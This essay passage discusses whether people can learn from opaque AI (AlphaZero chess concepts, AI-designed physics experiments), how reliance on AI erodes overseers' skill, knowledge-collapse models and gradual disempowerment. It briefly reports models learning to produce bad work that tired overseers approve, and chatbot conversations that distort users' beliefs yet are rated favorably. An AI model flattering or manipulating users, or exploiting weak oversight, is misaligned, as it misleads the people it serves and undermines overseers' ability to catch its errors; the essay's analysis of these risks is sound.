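In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness later allowed a queen sacrifice for a lasting advantage. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the teaching and two of four afterward.

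Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error (a measure of uncertainty due to chance) of 0.12. This standard error looks too small, because an average of 0.85 from eight gains, three ties and two losses, all in whole puzzles, implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests.

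The study also describes no control group of grandmasters who practiced on random AlphaZero positions, although the AI students had that comparison. The grandmasters may therefore have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than the specific concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level already search for non-obvious moves. They call the result a proof of concept. The scores may also understate what the players learned, since after the teaching they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

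The researchers struggled to put the concepts into words and warned that their descriptions might not capture them fully. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they acquired something like tacit knowledge from a machine, through examples instead of rules. This makes the method more widely useful, because people can learn a concept from a model without anyone first putting it into words, but it also makes it harder to tell how much the grandmasters understood.

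### Physics that nobody understands

Scientists usually want to understand a solution as well as find it. The physicist Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen, who uses AI to design experiments, warns of a "dystopia of future science" in which computers find solutions that physicists can no longer understand. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports the warning in its summary of a magazine excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*. Krenn does not think this future is inevitable, but he considers it unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

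*Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes how Krenn's group learned from quantum experiments designed by computer. In 2017, the group studied one such design and learned a new way to entangle photons, which means creating a quantum link between particles of light. Understanding a design like this usually took weeks. The group later built Theseus, a program that represents quantum experiments as graphs and removes unnecessary parts. People can usually understand its solutions immediately. In one case, the researchers recognized why a solution for simple quantum systems worked and extended the idea to more complex ones.

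Gravitational-wave detectors measure tiny distortions of space, and hundreds of researchers have worked on their design over the last 20 to 30 years. Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used AI to find more than a dozen new designs that should, in theory, be more sensitive. They can calculate how the designs would perform, but after half a year of analysis they still did not understand the overall idea behind them.

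Krenn and Champion borrow a test of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. By their test, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it and can recognize the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. An engineer who understood the new detectors could predict, before running the software, roughly what moving a mirror would do. Krenn's group understood the photon design in this sense, but not the detectors.

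Krenn and Champion argue that a machine's solution must contain new ideas if it outperforms every human design, but this does not necessarily follow. A detector could be better because of a thousand small adjustments, none of which would help anyone design another detector. Simplifying the design can help show whether it contains a new idea. If researchers remove nearly all the unusual parts and most of the improvement remains, the parts they kept probably contain an idea worth learning.

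De Regt and Dieks's test also applies to mathematics. The shortened version of the Riemann proof is easier to study than the original, but that alone does not mean anyone understands it.

Krenn and Champion propose a "Teacher AI" that would explain other AI systems' discoveries, draw diagrams, set exercises and track what the student has understood. They doubt that looking inside a model is the best way to learn from it, since people learn from one another without examining anyone's neurons. They knew of no practical effort to build such a teacher for science. Students would need an independent way to check its explanations, because a fluent explanation could satisfy them without being right. Exercises provide that check if students can test their predictions against a simulation or an experiment.

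Been Kim, a researcher on the chess study, also wants to teach people at least some of the knowledge in these models. Newsroom America's summary cautions that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. A grandmaster can win by finding the right move without being able to explain it, but the summary says scientists would probably be dissatisfied if they could not fully explain their methods to colleagues.

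### What Go and chess players have that most workers lack

Go and chess players learn within hours whether they have won, and a program can grade every move. But a manager who rejects a job applicant usually never finds out how that person would have done. Without such feedback, someone who disagrees with an AI cannot tell which of them was right, and so does not know what to learn.

Go players also have an almost unlimited supply of examples. They can ask a program about any position, try a different move and see the likely result. A nurse cannot treat the same patient twice to compare two decisions. A model could simulate the other decision, but the nurse would have to trust its prediction, whereas a Go player can try the move in a real game.

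Motivation may be the biggest difference between Go players and most employees. Using AI during a professional match is cheating, so players benefit from it only by learning something they can use unaided. After losing to AlphaGo, Lee Sedol said that the program "made me realize that I must study Go more". Most employees can use AI while they work, and their employers pay for the finished product, so they get no more credit for finding out why an answer is correct than for accepting it.

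The chess concepts were also unusually teachable because the researchers had discarded almost all the other candidates before showing the grandmasters any puzzles. An AI tool used at work gives whatever answer the task requires, whether or not the user can learn from it, and nobody orders the answers to help a beginner.

Some jobs come closer to these conditions than others. Programmers can run tests, and the customer-support agents described earlier kept some of their improvement when their AI assistant was out of service. A hospital could create the conditions deliberately by having radiologists read each scan alone, compare their reading with the model's, and check both against the biopsy result. This would take longer than accepting the model's reading, so the hospital would have to treat learning as part of the job.

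## Would a decline in human competence matter?

The worries about opaque AI and about declining human skill can each stand alone, but together they form a stronger argument:

1. People hand tasks over to AI when it does them better or more cheaply.
2. Those who stop doing a task lose the skill, and beginners never acquire it.
3. Nobody can find an opaque system's errors by reading its rules, so competent people have to judge its outputs.
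4. The more people rely on AI, therefore, the less able they are to oversee it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) sums this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". It also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers train models partly on people's feedback, so if tired overseers approve bad work, later models may learn to produce more of it.

Only step 3 of the argument involves opacity. Doctors could read the pneumonia model's asthma rule, but they still had to know medicine to see that it was dangerous. So even a readable model requires competent people, but a few experts can check its rules once for every patient. An opaque model's outputs have to be judged case by case, which takes many more skilled people.

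### Objections to the argument

Institutions can refuse to hand a task over to AI. Go tournaments forbid players to use it, and the players have kept improving. But a tournament exists for the contest itself, whereas patients want a hospital to find their tumors. If AI finds more tumors than doctors do, a hospital that keeps the work for its doctors gives them practice but misses tumors that AI would have found. The hospital can avoid this by having doctors read each scan before they see the AI's answer, but then it has to pay for both readings.

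The evidence that experts lose skill is also thin. Most experiments cover a single session and show people failing to learn, rather than losing skills they already had. People may also be able to regain a lost skill by practicing. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers rotate overseers, train them to notice fatigue and protect their skills in the field they supervise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) concludes that human oversight will last only if organizations invest in it. Organizations may be reluctant to do so, because practice costs money every month and brings a visible benefit only when the AI fails.

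Perhaps people don't need to do the checking themselves. Wood and Rebera accept that another machine, which doesn't get tired or distracted, may sometimes be the right overseer. But they argue that human judgment can't be reduced to rules, because otherwise developers would have built it into the machines. This argument is weak against machine learning, which can pick up skills from examples when nobody can write down the rules. A stronger objection is that AI reviewers often share the blind spots of the AI they review.

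Even if every step is right, the conclusion proves less than it seems to, because oversight can get worse while results get better:

Errors that get through = AI's error rate × (1 − share of errors that people catch)

Suppose an AI makes a mistake in 10% of cases and people catch 80% of the mistakes, leaving uncaught mistakes in 2% of cases. Some years later, the AI makes a mistake in only 1% of cases, and people, now out of practice, catch 30% of the mistakes. Uncaught mistakes now remain in 0.7% of cases, so the results are better even though oversight is weaker.

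However, people may not know how well they are doing, because they estimate the AI's error rate from the errors they catch. In the later period they catch 3 errors in every 1,000 cases. If they believe they still catch 80% of errors, they will conclude that they miss fewer than 1 per 1,000 cases, when they actually miss 7. The average also leaves out severity, and one error that shuts down a power grid could outweigh thousands of small improvements.

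### How many competent people are enough?

Human skill has practical uses even when AI is better on average. People can take over when the AI fails, catch its errors, and discover things it has missed. These uses require very different numbers of people. Suppose a country has 10,000 radiologists who each read 10,000 scans a year, and AI replaces all but 100 of them. Those 100 can read a million scans a year, which is plenty to measure the AI's error rate on a random sample. But if the AI broke down, they could do only 1% of the work. Discovery is harder to plan for, since nobody knows in advance which student will have the new idea.

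One objection to this worry is that everyone already depends on experts they cannot check. An airline passenger can't judge the pilot's flying, but other pilots can, and they train and test their colleagues. Most people can safely know little about most subjects as long as enough experts remain who can judge a system without relying on it. A modest decline in everyone's skill may therefore matter less than the loss of a field's last independent experts.

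### Writing and calculators

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written around 370 BCE, Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful and let them seem wise without being wise. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, note that the printing press, the telephone and the internet raised similar fears. They argue that this record should make people more skeptical of the latest alarm, although it does not prove the alarm false.

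Socrates was probably right that writing would lead people to memorize less, but he was wrong about how much this would matter, since a written page preserves a text more reliably than memory does, and readers can compare it with other texts. Calculators likewise made many people slower at long division, and few of them mind. These precedents are good evidence that people can lose a skill without much harm, but much weaker evidence that people could do without whichever skills AI replaces.

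Kallel and El Louadi think the analogy fails because AI can replace the reasoning itself, whereas earlier tools mostly stored or transmitted its results. But a calculator also replaces reasoning when it does long division. Other differences are more convincing. A calculator does a narrow job by a known rule and is almost never wrong, so nobody has to stay in practice to catch its mistakes. Its user still decides what to calculate and whether the answer is plausible. A language model can take over those decisions too, and its errors are harder to predict.

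The analogy is therefore strongest for narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check and weakest for open-ended judgments, such as whether a patient can safely go home.

### How sensible choices can shrink shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a loss of knowledge that individuals have no reason to prevent. The model separates general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works hard on a difficult case learns about the patient and also adds a little to what the profession knows. The doctor is rewarded for treating the patient well, but the addition to general knowledge mostly benefits other people.

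In this model, AI gives accurate advice about the particular case, so the doctor sensibly puts in less effort and the patient is no worse off. But the profession learns less, so the next generation of doctors inherits less general knowledge. Their effort then achieves less, because a doctor who doesn't understand diseases can learn little from symptoms, and they put in even less.

The stock of general knowledge changes from one generation to the next according to

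1 / X_next = 1 / (X + A) + S

X measures how precisely people know a general fact about the world, and A is what the current generation's effort adds to that precision. S is how much the world changes between generations, which makes old knowledge less accurate. Suppose S is 0.1 and both X and A are 5. Then 1/10 + 0.1 = 0.2, and 1/0.2 = 5, so X stays at 5 because people learn just enough to replace what goes out of date. If AI leads them to cut A to 1, X falls to 3.75 in the next generation, then to 3.2, and settles at about 2.7. In the full model it would fall further, since A shrinks along with X.

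Whether general knowledge can disappear completely depends on how sharply people cut their effort when it becomes less rewarding. The critical elasticity is 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). If the elasticity is lower, more accurate AI shrinks general knowledge but doesn't eliminate it. If it is higher, general knowledge eventually falls to zero once AI accuracy passes a certain level, however much people start with. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse. In both cases, human welfare generally rises with AI accuracy at first and then falls.

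Several assumptions drive these results:

- People react strongly enough. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the paper does not measure the elasticity. They expect licensing, liability and professional pride to keep doctors and engineers working hard whatever AI can do.
- Advice about a particular case is worthless to someone without general knowledge. This is too strong, since a patient who takes the right pill can recover without understanding how it works. If AI supplied the general knowledge as well as the advice, people could know very little and still be well off.
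- AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AlphaFold's protein structures show that it can, and Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention AI's search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a source of real novelty. In an extension of the model where AI does add some, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, but more accurate AI still reduces it. That extension keeps AI's contribution fixed. In Kallel and El Louadi's version, the contribution can grow as AI improves, and the loss may then become a gain.
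- Each generation consists of identical people who make one choice and are then replaced. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real generations overlap, and argues that including this would change the main results about stability.

Other research suggests that the way people copy from AI matters too. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox. In this paradox, copying takes less effort than learning, but if too many people copy, too few find out when the world has changed, and the population ends up no better off than if nobody had copied. The paradox disappeared when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after a copied answer failed. This solution works only for people who notice the failure and can still learn the task.

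Peterson uses the term "knowledge collapse" for a different process. *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that language models favor typical answers, so people who rely on them for convenience could encounter fewer unusual ideas. Public knowledge could then narrow even if everyone worked as hard as before.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose suspending AI advice until general knowledge recovers, and then permanently capping its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi reply that no company has an incentive to make its product worse. They prefer the model's other remedy, better sharing of what people learn, which increases both general knowledge and welfare. For example, hospitals could publish the cases in which doctors rightly overruled an AI. This remedy makes sense even if a collapse is unlikely, because other doctors could use the information.

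### Losing influence

People have some power over governments and companies because these institutions need their work, taxes and cooperation. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that AI could gradually remove this dependence, even if no AI seizes power. They call this gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes it as a process in which AI replaces human labor and economic decision-making, produces much of the culture, and runs an effective state without democratic participation.

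The scenario does not require anyone to lose a skill. A translator who is as good as ever still loses bargaining power if AI does the job for a hundredth of the price. But loss of skill could make the process harder to reverse. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that treat human deliberation as a delay to be avoided and delegate more and more, until people lose the capacity to contest decisions at all. That last claim is too strong, because people can object to a decision that harms them without being able to make a better one, though they would find it hard to argue for an alternative.

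Countries that live off oil offer a partial precedent. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments neglect their citizens when most of their income comes from oil rather than citizens' labor, and gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples. It claims that most people in such countries live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Those two countries better support the narrower claim that a government that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes may provide for them without giving them much say.

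*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, replies that people would still own companies and other capital after their wages disappeared, and could tax any income AI systems earned. It argues that the convincing versions of the scenario either need AI with the wrong goals or leave a small group of people in power. Its author guesses that all of humanity losing power to AI with the right goals is a tenth as likely as either of those outcomes, and suggests that handing decisions to such AI might even be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

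This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power. It is much less reassuring for people who own little, and the essay accepts that power could become extremely concentrated. Formal ownership may not guarantee control either. The British monarch formally approves every act of Parliament but does not decide what the acts contain.

Another proposed safeguard is to give each person an AI representative. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that companies and states would have representatives too. A person who sues a large company today faces lawyers with human limits. In the future, the company could buy far more computing power for its AI representative than the person could. The essay concludes that personal representatives would help somewhat, but that people would also need something like a state committed to preserving their influence.

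Jedlička instead objects that the scenario includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. People who see their influence shrinking may organize, strike or vote for restrictions. In a small example, Meta's employees petitioned against the recording of their work and won the right to pause it. But a strike pressures an employer only while the employer needs the strikers, so this kind of resistance works best early. Some people may also see no need to resist. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) links gradual disempowerment to chatbot conversations in which users' beliefs, values or actions become distorted, and Mitchell and colleagues note that users rated such conversations favorably.

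### Understanding for its own sake

If an AI never made mistakes, never broke down, made every discovery and did not change who held political power, the practical and political reasons to keep human competence would disappear. Some people would still feel that something was missing.

Immanuel Kant's account of enlightenment helps explain why a decline in human competence would matter. In *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope* (Issues in Science and Technology), a 2021 review of *The Age of AI*, Marc Rotenberg quotes Kant's motto, "Have the courage to use your own understanding". He adds that Kant was concerned about people deferring to "guardians" who impose their judgment on others, and doubts that Kant would welcome a world dominated by opaque machines. Berkowitz (2023), in *The New Human-Machine World*, likewise fears that knowledge will again be beyond human reach, belonging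 this time to machines instead of God.

Kant's motto is an argument against deferring to others without thinking, not against relying on them. Someone who asks how often a model has been right, and in what conditions, is using their own understanding even if the model is opaque. But that person understands only the model's record, whereas a student who follows a proof learns why the theorem is true. Many people value that kind of understanding for its own sake, just as people still play chess although computers beat them.

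The value of understanding is a good reason to give everyone a real chance to learn. It is a weaker reason to keep people in particular jobs, because a patient should not have to accept a worse diagnosis so that a doctor can enjoy working it out.

### Is the spread of AI inevitable?

Some critics reject how Kissinger and his co-authors framed the subject. Rotenberg's review in *Issues in Science and Technology* calls the 2018 essay remarkable but accuses *The Age of AI* of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He points to the book's claim that failing to use an AI that outperforms people "may appear increasingly as perverse or even negligent".

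The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* (2021) makes the same objection more bluntly. Schmidt had predicted that computers would increasingly set their own agenda, and asked what would happen to people's sense of themselves when they were no longer the most intelligent. The article responds, "Well, maybe don't let them go there?" It also doubts that AI will live up to its promoters' claims. Progress since then has made much of that doubt outdated, but the objection that people have a choice doesn't depend on AI being weak.

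Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. The critics are right that hospitals, schools and governments can decide which tasks to hand over, but deciding alone is much harder for any of them. A hospital that pays for unaided practice has higher costs than its competitors, and in the knowledge-collapse model, doctors' individually sensible choices together produce a result that none of them wanted. A licensing body could change this by requiring regular unaided practice from every radiologist, so no hospital would lose business to competitors that skipped it.
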